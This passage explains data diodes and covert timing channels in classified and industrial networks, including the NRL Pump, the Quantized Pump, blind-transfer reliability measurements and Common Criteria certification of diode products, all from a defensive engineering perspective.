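The owner can make theft harder by restricting what may cross the link. Jones and Bowersox worried that a corrupt election computer might leak the secret keys that prove its results are genuine, letting an attacker forge results. The computer could hide the keys in the pauses between characters or in harmless variations of the text, such as an extra space. Jones and Bowersox therefore require every line to have exactly one permitted form, which observers or a simple program can check. They considered the pauses a mild threat, since most operating systems make them hard to control, but still recommended that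 source code auditors look for uneven delays.

These restrictions protect large secrets, such as a model's weights, much better than small ones, such as the passwords and keys that guard them. At 9,600 baud, the fastest speed reported, the link would carry about 16 lines a second. If a dishonest program hid one bit in each line, it could leak a 128-bit key in eight seconds, but a gigabyte of drawings would take almost 16 years.

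## Classified networks: links that only let data in

A malicious program inside a plant can send stolen files over the plant's outbound link. An intelligence agency prevents this by reversing the link so that it only lets data in, which engineers call low-to-high transfer, but the sending computer then gets no confirmation that a file arrived.

### A public report on its way to a secret network

Suppose analysts who follow a foreign navy want newspapers, shipyard accounts and government press releases on the same screen as their secret files. A computer on the agency's ordinary network collects several thousand public reports a day, packs them into one file each night and sends it through the link. The receiving computer unpacks the file and adds the reports to a library on the secret network.

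An analyst can't ask for a particular report over the link, because the request would have to travel from high to low. A series of requests about one shipyard would also show outsiders what the agency is interested in. The low computer therefore collects far more than anyone will read, and the analysts choose what to read on the secret network, where outsiders can't watch them.

Suppose someone hides malware in one of the reports, and it spreads until it controls every machine on the secret network. The malware finds the file that names an informant and orders the receiving computer to transmit it, but no fibre leads back to the low side. The agency can keep the name secret without knowing the malware is there.

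The agency still has reason to scan what it imports, because malware can delete or falsify files even if it cannot send them out. To release a finished report to the low side, the analysts need a separate path with a guard.

### What the missing reply costs

On an ordinary network, the sender keeps a copy of each message until an acknowledgement arrives, then deletes the copy and sends the next message. If the reply reports an error, or no reply comes within a set time, it sends the message again. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, call a transfer reliable if the sender can tell either that the message arrived or that it has to send it again. On a one-way link, the sender gets no replies, so it can't tell either of these things. It also gets no signal to slow down when the receiver falls behind or to stop when the receiver crashes.

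Moskowitz and Kang illustrate the problem with a payroll example. A program on the high side calculates employees' pay from the hours they worked, which a low database records and resets to zero each week. The database shouldn't reset the hours until the payroll program has read them. If the payroll program isn't allowed to report that it has finished, the database has to keep old versions of the hours. Its storage is limited, so it must eventually delete some of them, and it can't check that the payroll program has used them.

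The Bell–LaPadula model's two ways of moving data upwards don't need a reply, but both have drawbacks. In the first, read-down, a high program checks the low side's message buffer. Checking constantly wastes processor time, but if the high program checks once a second, the low program can post at most one message a second without risking overwriting an unread one. Read-down suits a single computer better than a pair of networks, because reading across a network normally starts with a request. Moskowitz and Kang mention a controversy over how a high program can send such requests without revealing its activity.

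The second, blind write-up, is how a bare inward link works. A message can vanish because the high side's buffer is full, the network is congested or the receiving computer is switched off. *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols* describes how Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues built and compared the main methods of low-to-high transfer at the University of Arizona in the 1990s. They thought blind write-up was too unreliable for practical use, so they looked for ways to let some kind of reply through.

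### Acknowledgements as a signal

The simplest compromise is an acknowledgement filter, a gateway that passes data from low to high and only acknowledgements from high to low. An acknowledgement is too small to hold a file, so no file can pass from high to low.

The high side still decides when to send each acknowledgement, which is enough to create a covert channel. Suppose an attacker has planted a Trojan horse, a malicious program hidden inside a legitimate one, on each side of the filter. In a simple code described by Ogurtsov and colleagues, the high program acknowledges a packet at once to send a 0 and waits half a second to send a 1. The low program recovers the bits by timing the replies. Every acknowledgement is genuine, so the filter passes all of them.

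How much can leak this way depends on the delays. Engineers measure it by the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which the channel can carry information accurately over a long time. In *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996) consider a high program that can make each acknowledgement take either 1 or 2 milliseconds, so sending a 0 takes 1 millisecond and sending a 1 takes 2.

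To find the capacity, count the different messages that the high program can send in exactly k milliseconds, and call that number N(k). The last symbol was either a 0, which leaves k − 1 milliseconds for everything before it, or a 1, which leaves k − 2. So

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers. In 4 milliseconds the program can send five messages: 0000, 001, 010, 100 and 11. As k grows, the count rises by a factor of (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62, with each extra millisecond. Each doubling of the number of possible messages is worth one more bit, so the capacity is

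C = log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69 bits per millisecond,

or about 690 bits a second.

Kang and Moskowitz give the general form. If the shortest delay is θ and the other is 2θ, the capacity is 0.69/θ. A program that also uses delays of 3θ, 4θ and so on can do better, but never better than 1/θ. The shortest delay can't be less than the fixed time O that an acknowledgement takes when nothing holds it up, so no code of this kind can leak faster than

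C = 1/O.

The bound rises as networks get faster. An acknowledgement that takes 1 millisecond allows at most 1,000 bits a second, and one that takes a tenth of a millisecond allows up to 10,000, if the low program can still tell the delays apart.

Sending every acknowledgement after the same fixed delay could close the channel, but the delay would have to be long enough for the slowest reply the high side might need. Kang and colleagues rejected the idea because it would slow every transfer to that worst case.

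### A buffer between the two sides

A store-and-forward buffer separates the low side's exchange with the gateway from the gateway's exchange with the high side. The gateway stores each message from the low side and acknowledges it immediately. It then delivers the message to the high side and deletes its copy once the high side acknowledges it. As long as the buffer has room, the acknowledgement the low sender gets doesn't depend on anything the high side does.

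When the buffer is full, the gateway can't store a new message until the high side has accepted an old one. Kang and Moskowitz describe how two Trojan horses would use this:

1. The high program stops accepting messages while the low program keeps sending them, until the buffer is full.
2. The low program sends one more message, which has to wait for a space.
3. The high program accepts a message after a delay of θ to signal a 0, or 2θ to signal a 1.
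4. The gateway stores the waiting message and acknowledges it. The low program reads the bit from the delay.
5. The buffer is now full again, so the programs repeat from step 2.

Filling the buffer takes the attackers some time at the start. After that the buffer gives no protection, and the bound is 1/O, as for the acknowledgement filter. The channel exists only when the high side is the slowest part of the system. If the low side sends more slowly than the high side receives, the buffer never fills. If the gateway is the slowest part, its speed determines when each reply is sent and hides whatever the high side does.

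Ogurtsov and colleagues measured a real buffer of this kind and found that a 1 had to take at least twice as long as a 0 for the low side to detect it reliably. Because 1s take longer to send, the best code uses more 0s, which they calculated should make up 61.8% of the symbols. The channel was noisy, and although the low side almost always read a 0 correctly, only one acknowledgement in four carried enough timing information to identify a 1. The main cause was TCP, the standard internet protocol for reliable delivery, which lets a receiver confirm several packets with one acknowledgement and so removes most of the timings.

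Each acknowledgement therefore carried only about 0.1 bits. At 3 milliseconds per acknowledgement, Ogurtsov and colleagues estimated a leak of 33 bits a second. That is probably too high for their own equipment, because the 3 milliseconds came from a run with no covert signal. In the runs with a signal, the average delay was 25 to 31 milliseconds, which would give 3 or 4 bits a second, although those runs used deliberately long delays. But their computers had 66-megahertz processors and moved only 30 kilobytes a second through the buffer. The 33-bit figure is therefore more useful as an indication of how much noise ordinary network software adds than as a limit for a modern network.

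### The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

Kang and Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed the Pump to keep the buffer's reliability and remove most of its leak. Like the buffer, the Pump stores each message and acknowledges it to the low side itself, but it delays the acknowledgements so that they arrive at about the high side's average speed.

The Pump times how long the high side took to accept each of the last m messages and averages those times. Call the average H. When a new message arrives from the low side, the Pump stores it and then waits for a random time before it replies. Kang and Moskowitz choose the mean of that random delay so that the low side's average wait comes out equal to H:

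mean random delay = H − O − qS.

O is the fixed overhead of an acknowledgement, q is the probability that the buffer is full, and S is the average extra wait for a space when it is full.

Matching the two averages helps both speed and secrecy. If the low side got its replies faster than the high side accepted messages, the buffer would fill and the timing channel would open, and if it got them more slowly, the high side would sit idle. If a Trojan horse on the high side tries to fill the buffer by slowing down, H rises and the Pump slows the low sender too, so the buffer takes longer to fill and each covert bit takes longer to send.

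If the random delays followed a uniform distribution, a high program could send the low program a noise-free signal by holding an acknowledgement back past the maximum delay. Kang and Moskowitz instead use an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are rarer but a delay of any length can occur by chance.

They then worked through three ways of attacking the design. In one, the high program accepts m messages quickly to bring the average down, stalls for a time mθ so that the buffer fills, and sends a single symbol. Each symbol takes at least (2m + 1)θ. In another it tries to keep the buffer full all the time, but after each stall the Pump's replies are so slow that it has to wait at least mθ between symbols. In the third it ignores the buffer and signals by shifting the average itself. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse this one and offered 1/(mθ) as a bound they believed to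 be valid. If the average covers at least as many messages as the buffer has places, n, all three attacks stay below

C = 1/(nO),

which is the plain buffer's bound divided by n. With an overhead of 1 millisecond and a buffer of 100 messages, the bound falls from 1,000 bits a second to 10.

#### How far to trust the bound

Ogurtsov and colleagues objected that a list of three attacks is not a proof, because someone might find a fourth or combine the three in a way that leaks more. They pointed out that the high half of the Pump sends the low half a new value of the moving average with every packet. That value is many bits long and comes from the high network. A high program can't set it freely, but it can push it up or down. They also demonstrated a leak in which the Pump's delays rose and fell with the message, using an average over only 30 packets and about 100 packets for each covert bit.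 They chose those settings to make the leak easy to see, so the result shows that the channel exists but gives little indication of its usual size.

Implementing the Pump revealed another problem. TCP lets a receiver tell the sender how many more bytes it has room for. If the Pump raises that allowance by the number of bytes the high side has just accepted, the high side can leak up to 16 bits per packet to the low side by choosing that number. The Pump has to raise the allowance by a constant amount instead, or by the size of the low side's last message.

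A later analysis, *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011), treated the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback and derived an upper limit on its leak. It also gave a working scheme for sending data through the covert channel. If the Pump's random delays have a maximum, the scheme sends data at a rate above zero, so an attacker with enough time can send any amount. If the delays have no maximum, the scheme's rate is zero and only a limited number of bits get through.

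A real Pump can't wait for ever. Kang and Moskowitz wrote that a practical version would need to cut off the long tail of the exponential distribution so that every message eventually gets a reply. Such a Pump has a maximum delay, which puts it in the class where the leak never stops. A very long cut-off may make the leak extremely slow, but the designer has to work out how slow.

#### From theory to prototypes

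The Pump slows traffic little in ordinary use. Kang and colleagues say it performs as well as a plain buffer. Ogurtsov and colleagues measured it at about 10% slower, but that was with a covert signal running, when the Pump is supposed to slow traffic.

Building one was harder than designing it. Kang and colleagues describe two prototypes. One ran on an operating system that had passed a demanding security evaluation. To avoid losing messages in a crash, the prototype wrote each one to disk before replying, but the disk was too slow for a fast receiver. The operating system also had poor support for networking.

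The other prototype ran on a small computer under DOS, a very simple operating system, and adjusted the timing of TCP acknowledgements. It was faster but not fully reliable. A TCP acknowledgement confirms that the receiving computer's network software has the packet, but the program that wanted the data may not have saved it yet. If that program crashed before saving the data, the data would be lost, because the Pump would already have deleted its copy.

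Both versions also needed a small translation program for each application, because different applications require differently worded replies. Neither version could handle database queries or other requests for data, because the Pump returns only acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz concluded that getting from theory to a working device is "a hard road, full of many potholes". The US Navy later approved a production version, which went into use at many sites.

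### Setting the size of the leak in advance

The Quantized Pump, Ogurtsov and colleagues' own design, sets a limit on the leak instead of estimating it. It has a high half and a low half with a buffer between them. Every T seconds the high half sends the low half a single bit, which means either raise or lower the rate of acknowledgements by R. The high half chooses by comparing the rate at which the high network accepted data in the last T seconds with the current rate. Nothing else passes downwards, so the covert channel can carry at most 1/T bits a second, whatever programs an attacker has planted on either side. For example, setting T to 10 limits the leak to one bit every ten seconds.

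The low half never checks whether the buffer has room, as that would open another channel, so the buffer has to be big enough for the worst case. This occurs when the low side is sending at its top speed L and the high side suddenly accepts nothing. The rate then drops by R every T seconds until it reaches zero, and the buffer must hold

½ (L/R + 1) L T.

For a top speed of 100 kilobytes a second, steps of 10 kilobytes a second and T = 10 seconds, the standard Quantized Pump needs a 5.5-megabyte buffer. A variant that cuts the rate straight to zero needs only 1 megabyte, but it spends most of its time raising the rate again. In *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, slides by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues for the NDSS security symposium, the standard pump ran as fast as a plain buffer and the variant ran at 45% of that speed.

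When Ogurtsov and colleagues tightened the limit on the leak from 1 bit a second to a quarter of a bit, the transfer rate fell only from 9.7 to 9.0 kilobytes a second. The guarantee holds only if the two halves do not affect each other in any other way. If they share a processor, for example, the high half could signal by keeping it busy.

They also examined a design with no covert channel, which they call the Upwards Channel or one-way forwarder. It is a unidirectional gateway like a plant's, except that it carries data in instead of out. The low computer sends at no more than a fixed rate, and the high computer holds incoming data in a buffer. If the buffer overflows, data can be lost, because the low sender has already received its confirmation and has probably deleted its copy.

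David Goldschlag, who published the design, proposed adding a small trusted device to catch such failures. It confirms each message to the low side after a fixed time, so the timing carries no information. If the high side hasn't acknowledged the message by then, the device shuts the link down until somebody resets it by hand. A Trojan horse can send one signal by causing a shutdown, but it can't send another until the link is reset.

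### How well blind transfer works now

Ogurtsov and colleagues could only simulate the one-way forwarder because they didn't have the optical hardware. Story and den Besten used their $70 optical link to measure how often blind transfer fails. They ran 10,000 trials for each setting, sending one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data each time and comparing checksums at the two ends. A trial failed if it lost even one packet that the software could not reconstruct.

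Netcat, a basic tool that sends data with no protection against loss, succeeded in 93.89% of trials. At that rate, a nightly transfer of a report file would fail about once every 16 days.

The fibre rarely caused packet loss. Story and den Besten wrote a minimal transfer program to record which packets went missing, and found that on Linux 99.99% of the losses happened because the receiving program was too slow. The operating system keeps arriving packets in a small buffer until the program collects them. On Linux that buffer normally holds 213 kilobytes, which a one-gigabit link can fill in under 2 milliseconds. If the program is busy writing earlier data when the buffer fills, the system discards new packets. Losses from all other causes came to about one packet in 50 million.

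The best remedy is to have one thread (a strand of a program that runs alongside the others) collect packets while another writes them out. At 500 megabits a second, the minimal program succeeded in every trial when it worked this way and in 32.62% of trials when one thread did both jobs. Larger packets also helped on Linux, because the program had fewer to handle.

Slowing the transfer down sometimes lowered the success rate. With a single thread, the rate fell from 99.61% at full speed to 75.29% at 750 megabits a second and 32.62% at 500.

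Packets also tend to be lost in bursts. In the rare losses that a full buffer didn't explain, as many as 109 packets disappeared from one transfer, all close together. Spare data therefore protects best when it is sent some time apart from the data it backs up. Story and den Besten's finished program, pydiode, sends 100 packets and then the same 100 again, so it can recover from the loss of 100 packets in a row. UDPcast and lidi, two older open-source programs, use forward error correction, which adds extra packets that the receiver can use to calculate the missing ones.

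Every program except netcat had at least one setting that worked in all 10,000 trials on Linux:

| Program | Success at full speed with little or no protection | Fastest setting with no failures | Time for one gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | none available | – |
| UDPcast | 78.79% | 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets, 750 megabits a second | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 99.29% | repair data equal to 50% of the original | 1.61 s |
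| Minimal program | 99.81% to 99.95% | separate writing thread, largest packets, 500 megabits a second | 2.45 s |
| pydiode | 99.62% | everything sent twice, no speed limit | 2.35 s |

Ten thousand gigabits is 1.25 terabytes, so a perfect score means that much data crossed without an error. The failure rate could still be above zero, since a setting that fails three times in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of a clean run. That rate is negligible for a nightly file of newspapers, but somebody moving many terabytes should expect to resend a piece now and then.

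Some failures were not caused by lost packets. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never exited. A UDPcast receiver once hung for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening message. Story and den Besten's Macs crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours of continuous sending. Someone on the receiving side has to watch for gaps, as at a plant.

Someone on the high side who finds a file missing would naturally telephone the low side and ask for it again. But that call is also an acknowledgement. Malware on the receiving computer could spoil a transfer to signal a 1, and if the attacker could read a low-side log of the calls, he would get one bit from each nightly transfer. A 256-bit key would take about eight and a half months. The low side can avoid this by routinely sending every file several times, so that nobody has to call.

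### What a slow leak can carry

Suppose an attacker has a covert channel that carries 100 bits a second out of a secret network. At that rate, a one-terabyte model weight file (8 trillion bits) would take about 2,500 years to send, while a 256-bit encryption key would take 2.56 seconds.

The same sum for the other channels shows that no practical limit on speed protects both:

| Channel | Bits a second | One-terabyte file | 256-bit key |
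|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements after 1 or 2 milliseconds | 690 | 370 years | 0.4 seconds |
| The example above | 100 | 2,500 years | 2.6 seconds |
| Arizona's estimate for a plain buffer | 33 | 7,700 years | 8 seconds |
| Quantized Pump, T = 1 second | 1 | 250,000 years | 4 minutes |
| Quantized Pump, T = 10 seconds | 0.1 | 2.5 million years | 43 minutes |
| Blind write-up | 0 | never | never |

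Moskowitz and Kang made a related point about capacity, the measure engineers use for covert channels. Because capacity is an average over unlimited time, it can be zero for a channel that leaks something important at the start. One of their channels takes 1 clock tick to send its first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and keeps doubling. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, and n/(2ⁿ − 1) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. Another of their channels sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but if those 100 bits belong to a 128-bit key, the attacker has only 28 left to guess, which leaves about 270 million possibilities that one computer can try quickly.

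They therefore proposed a "small message criterion", under which a designer also has to decide how long and how accurate a tolerable leaked message can be. This criterion affects how to read the 2011 result that a Pump with unlimited random delays lets only a limited number of bits through the scheme studied there. That limit is reassuring for a terabyte file, but for a key the designer needs to know whether it is ten bits or a thousand.

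Many secrets on a classified network are as short as a key. A covert channel running at 100 bits a second can leak an informant's 20-character name (160 bits) in 1.6 seconds, and the date of an operation in less. This is one reason an agency might accept the lost packets of a true one-way link even though a Pump would be more convenient. Covert channels matter less to a plant that only needs to keep commands out, because a covert channel into the plant is useless without a program already inside to read it.

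The owner of a very large secret can accept a slow leak, but only if no small secret unlocks it. Encryption often creates such a small secret, the key. People treat encrypted files as safe to keep almost anywhere, so copies end up in backups and on ordinary servers. A thief who has one of those copies needs only the key, and a covert channel that would take 2,500 years to carry the terabyte file can carry the key in a few seconds.

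The key that decrypts a large file should not sit on any computer that can influence a reply to the outside, however slow or noisy the reply is. It could sit behind a link that returns nothing, or in a separate device that decrypts data on request and never gives out the key. The device protects the key only if it has no flaw, whereas the link only has to be one-way. The owner can also keep every encrypted copy inside the secret network, so that a stolen key opens nothing the thief can reach. Changing the key regularly helps less than it seems to, because a copy stolen last month still opens with last month's key.

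## What has to be proved about the link in each direction

A one-way link protects a secret or a reactor only if nothing on the receiving side can affect the sending side, and the owner has to prove this for either direction. The directions differ in how faint an effect can do harm. An agency with an inward link has to worry about a flickering light or a power supply that cuts out at chosen moments, which could signal secrets to the outside. A power station with an outward link could tolerate either defect for years, because a signal that reaches the station does nothing until something there acts on it.

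### A pair of spies and a lone saboteur

To leak secrets through an inward link, a program on the secret network works with an accomplice who controls, or can at least watch, a computer on the low side. With a code arranged beforehand, the program can signal through anything that it can change and the accomplice can observe.

A weak signal slows a leak but doesn't stop it, because the program can send each bit many times. If the noise varies at random from one measurement to the next, averaging n measurements shrinks it by a factor of √n. Suppose the signal is 1/100 the size of the noise. Averaging 360,000 measurements cuts the noise to 1/600 of its original size, so the signal is then six times larger than the noise. At 1,000 measurements a second, each bit takes six minutes and a 256-bit key takes about 26 hours.

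The program can arrive over the link itself, hidden in one of the reports that the agency imports.

A saboteur who attacks an outward link may control the whole office network, but he starts with no help inside the plant. He can do harm only if his signal reaches equipment there that turns it into data, and a program then acts on that data. If a connector has no detector behind it, shining light into it has no effect, however often he repeats it.

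### A status light, a slow reply and a planted program

Suppose the receiving computer stands in a rack with a glass door, and its status light faces a webcam that belongs to the sending side. If the link carries data into the secret network, a program on that network can blink the light ten times a second, and the accomplice can read a 256-bit key from the webcam's picture in 26 seconds, even though the diode is working perfectly.

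With an outward link, the saboteur controls the computer with the light, and the webcam belongs to the plant. He can blink any message he likes, but the webcam's software will store the pictures and no program in the plant will search them for instructions. The agency therefore has to include the rack's position in its proof, while for the plant it is a routine matter.

Suppose the link returns acknowledgements. On an inward link, a high program can leak secrets by varying when the acknowledgements arrive. On an outward link, the saboteur can also vary their timing, but the plant's software uses it only to decide when to send the next reading. He can slow or stall the transfer, which may matter if the historian is waiting for a reply, but he cannot close a valve by delaying acknowledgements.

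The plant's main risk comes from the contents of the acknowledgements. Software inside the plant has to read each one, and a malformed reply might exploit a flaw in that software and take over the computer. A filter that rewrites every reply into one fixed form but leaves the timing alone would therefore remove most of the plant's risk and hardly any of the agency's.

If a controller arrived from the factory with a hidden program that watches for the saboteur's signal, the plant too faces a cooperating sender and receiver. One bit is enough to trigger the program. Even a channel that carries one bit every ten seconds could deliver a new 10-kilobyte program in about nine days, so the saboteur could change his plan after the controller was installed.

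A plant that takes the threat of hidden code seriously needs the same evidence about faint signals as an intelligence agency does. It gets less protection, because even a perfect link only stops the saboteur from choosing the moment of attack or revising the plan after the code is in place, and the code can still act on a fixed date.

### What to check

The physical checks are nearly the same in both directions, but a failed check has different consequences:

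| What to check | Inward link, secrets on the receiving side | Outward link, controls on the sending side |
|---|---|---|
| A working path back through the hardware | Files can leave | Commands can enter |
| A covert channel through timing, lights or power | Harmful at almost any speed | Harmful if planted code is inside, otherwise mostly a nuisance |
| Radio and electrical emissions | The receiving computer may broadcast secrets | The sending computer mostly broadcasts readings that the link already publishes |
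| Failure of the link | A program on the high side must not be able to signal by causing failures | A failure must not stop or confuse the plant |
| A link installed backwards | Secrets can leave | Commands can enter |
| A forgotten parallel cable | Gives the program a way out | Gives the saboteur a way in |
| Control of the hardware | The agency should hold the end that cannot transmit | The plant should hold the end that cannot receive |

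A diode's power supply can provide a covert channel even when the device has no path back for data. The Dutch company Fox Crypto makes a diode that connects to the sending network by two fibres, one that brings the data in and one that carries light back so that ordinary equipment there detects a link partner, much as the splitter does in Story and den Besten's link. A program on the receiving network that could switch the diode's power, perhaps through a socket that staff control over the network, could turn this light off and on. Its accomplice on the sending network would read the bits from the interruptions.

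*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) therefore requires the owner to power the device in a way that nobody can control from the receiving network. An earlier version, *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode* (Gedrojc, 2010), had no such condition. On an outward link, the same trick would make the plant's equipment report that the connection had dropped and returned. That is harmless unless the plant has an automatic response to a dropped connection, which the saboteur could then trigger.

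Whether emissions escape depends on the building as much as on the device. The German company secunet sells an inward gateway that contains a diode and is approved for networks up to SECRET. According to its 2018 data sheet, the diode was evaluated for the approval, and the owner chooses the emission protection for the diode and the computers on each side according to how well the site blocks signals. An agency that bought the approved diode and put an unshielded receiving computer beside an outside wall could leak secrets by radio.

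If a single link is installed backwards, someone soon notices because the expected data stop arriving. With a spare link, the mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose an agency installs two links side by side in case one breaks, and a technician turns one of them round. The correct link keeps delivering files every night, so nobody has a reason to check the other, which could now carry secrets out. Gedrojc assumed only that the diode was the sole connection between the two networks. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh allow several units, provided they all point the same way.

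Every vendor whose claims appear below assumes that the diode is the only connection between the two networks, and leaves the owner to make sure of it. Certifying the diode can't rule out a forgotten cable. The agency also has to count anything that both networks share, such as a clock, a cooling controller or a printer, as a connection, because a program can signal through any of them. A plant can rank its shared equipment by whether the plant's side takes input from it.

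Physical control matters because a link's direction depends on particular parts at particular ends. In Story and den Besten's $70 link, tape covers the transmitter on the receiving side. On an inward link that tape is in the agency's own building, but on an outward link it is in the office, where the plant expects attackers. Somebody at the office converter could move the fibre to the transmitter and shine light back towards the plant. Most of that light would probably end at the plant's own transmitter, but some might reflect into the loop that feeds the plant's light detector, which still works. The plant would do better to keep both converters in its own locked room and run only a copper cable to the office.

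Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh's general rule is that the owner must store and operate the diode under whichever side's physical security rules are stricter. Gedrojc had asked for the high side's rules, assuming that the diode would protect a high network.

### The Common Criteria and their levels

Few buyers can take a diode apart, so many rely on a certificate. Most certificates for these devices are issued under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the threats the product counters, the assumptions made about its surroundings, and the parts of the product the claims cover. An independent laboratory checks the product against the security target, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

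The evidence comes in seven packages called Evaluation Assurance Levels, or EALs:

| Level | Official description |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested |

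"Formally" here means with a mathematical specification and proof, and "semiformally" means in a notation with strict rules but without full proof. A plus sign means the vendor has added evidence beyond the package.

A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means more evidence for the vendor's claims, but it does not mean that the vendor claims more or that the product would resist an attack the vendor left out. Gedrojc wrote a security target for the Fox diode at EAL4+ in January 2010 and another at EAL7+ that June. The extra evidence at EAL7 includes a formal model of the security policy, a complete mapping from the design to the finished device, and independent testing of everything instead of a sample.

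A diode suits EAL7 unusually well. The Fox device contains no software, firmware or memory, and its whole policy is that information may go only from the sending side to the receiving side. A vendor can model that rule formally in a few lines, whereas a gateway that runs an operating system would need a proof about millions of lines of code.

*Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023) describes how the laboratory Riscure tested the device. Riscure's evaluators repeated a selection of the vendor's tests, then spent ten days on attacks meant to disturb the device. The receiving-side connector contains a light detector that the maker left unconnected, and the evaluators measured how much of a signal from that detector could reach the power supply. This is the right test against a cooperating pair, since it checks for a leak through a part that is supposed to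 be inactive. Riscure's figures are in a confidential report, so a buyer knows that the device passed but not by how much.

Ton also warns that the device is "critically dependent" on its surroundings and on secure delivery. The owner has to follow the installation manual exactly. TrustCB's *Certificate* (2025), reissued to correct the company's name to Sentyron, is valid until September 2028 and covers only the evaluated versions in their evaluated configuration.

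Other countries recognise this certificate only up to EAL2 under the worldwide agreement and up to EAL4 under the European one. A foreign agency that wants to rely on the formal proof has to decide for itself whether to trust the Dutch evaluation.

### Three security targets

Two other public security targets cover gateways that contain software. *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024) describes a pair of Linux computers joined by one-way fibre. ST Engineering (2022) describes a single box containing two circuit boards with separate power supplies. Both vendors removed the detector from the sending end and the light source from the receiving end, so the owner of either network can check the direction at their own end.

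| | Fox diode | OPSWAT NetWall | ST Engineering 5282 and 5283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | EAL7+ | EAL4+ | EAL4+ |
| Software inside the evaluated boundary | None | The programs that send and receive over the fibre | Linux and the services that translate protocols and carry data over the fibre |
| Outside the boundary | The computers on each side | Web interface, configuration database, protocol connectors, standard fibre cards | Management portal and file system |
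| Threats in the formal claim | The receiving side leaks to the sending side or tampers with it | Leak to the sending side, tampering with either side, exposure of the sending network's addresses | Leak to the sending side |

OPSWAT and ST Engineering both added the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators must search for flaws that a highly capable attacker could use. The EAL7 package contains the same grade, so the two gateways' evaluations fall short of Fox's mainly in the proof of the design and the completeness of the testing.

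#### Whether one claim covers both directions

Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh define a single threat for both uses of the Fox diode. A person or program on the receiving side tries to leak that side's secrets or corrupt the sending side, and either attack requires sending data back through the device. The security target lists confidentiality and integrity as separate objectives, but the same two requirements support both. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh add that owners usually need only one of the two objectives.

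In 2010 Gedrojc claimed only confidentiality for the device. He called the industrial use an "alternative setup" and wrote that it did not change the device's security function. He was right about the hardware, but the two uses differ in their surroundings, which the later changes to the claim mostly concern.

ST Engineering's introduction also promises both guarantees, but its formal list contains only the leak. A plant that buys this product gets a certificate that addresses the agency's problem rather than its own. The plant loses little, because the formal objective bans all data from the receiving side to the sending side, and an evaluator looking for leaks has to consider fainter signals than a lone saboteur could use. An agency would take a much bigger risk by buying a device whose evaluators had looked only for ways to send commands into a plant.

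OPSWAT's list is the longest, and parts of it suit only one use. Hiding the sending network's addresses helps a plant keep the layout of its control network from the office, but it does little for an agency that imports newspapers from the internet.

Fernández Otero also lists an attack by the sending side on the receiving side, which a one-way link normally permits. He argues that most such attacks need feedback from the target, which the link doesn't provide. That is true of an intruder who explores a network by hand, but a hostile document that runs as soon as somebody opens it needs no feedback, and an agency with an inward link should expect such documents. The formal claim therefore overstates how well the link counters this threat.

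Both gateway vendors assume that the administrators or users are trustworthy and will follow the instructions. An owner who fears a bribed employee needs some other measure, such as a rule that nobody works on the link alone.

#### Which software matters

A flaw in a gateway's software cannot reverse the link, as ST Engineering points out about its own product. The harm a flaw can do depends on which side of the link the software runs on and which side the owner wants to protect.

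On an inward link, the receiving software runs inside the secret network and reads files that an attacker may have written to break it, so the agency has a strong reason to want that software evaluated. The evaluated boundary of OPSWAT's product includes the program that takes data off the fibre, but not the connector that then handles the data in protocols such as email.

On an outward link, the sending software reads data from the plant, which the saboteur doesn't control. Evaluating the receiving software would help keep the office's copy of the readings accurate, but the plant's pumps don't depend on it.

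Fox-IT reported that an outside audit found vulnerabilities in version 3.4.3 and earlier of the software it supplies for use with its diode. The company wrote that the flaws never compromised the diode itself. That is a fair account of the hardware, but it would reassure a power station more than an agency that ran the software on its secret network. The EAL7+ certificate does not cover the flaws, because the certified device contains no software.

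### New Zealand's table

Government rules usually tell agencies how much assurance to buy. The Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, sets minimum levels in its information security manual. The November 2025 edition, in the section GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), makes these mandatory for one-way gateways:

| High network | Low network | Required diode |
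|---|---|---|
| RESTRICTED | UNCLASSIFIED or RESTRICTED | EAL2, or one that meets a protection profile |
| CONFIDENTIAL | UNCLASSIFIED up to CONFIDENTIAL | High assurance |
| SECRET | UNCLASSIFIED up to SECRET | High assurance |
| TOP SECRET | UNCLASSIFIED up to TOP SECRET | High assurance |

A protection profile is a standard list of requirements for a whole type of product, which spares each vendor from inventing its own.

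The requirement depends on how secret the high network is, not on the difference in classification between the two networks. A link between two TOP SECRET networks needs the same high-assurance diode as a link from the internet to a TOP SECRET network. This makes sense if the main worry is the value of what could leak.

GCSB gives two reasons for its rules. The first is that a diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to release the information. A cooperating pair would make this kind of attack, sending a program in and getting secrets out. The second is that the more highly classified the network, the more confidence an agency needs that the diode works as claimed.

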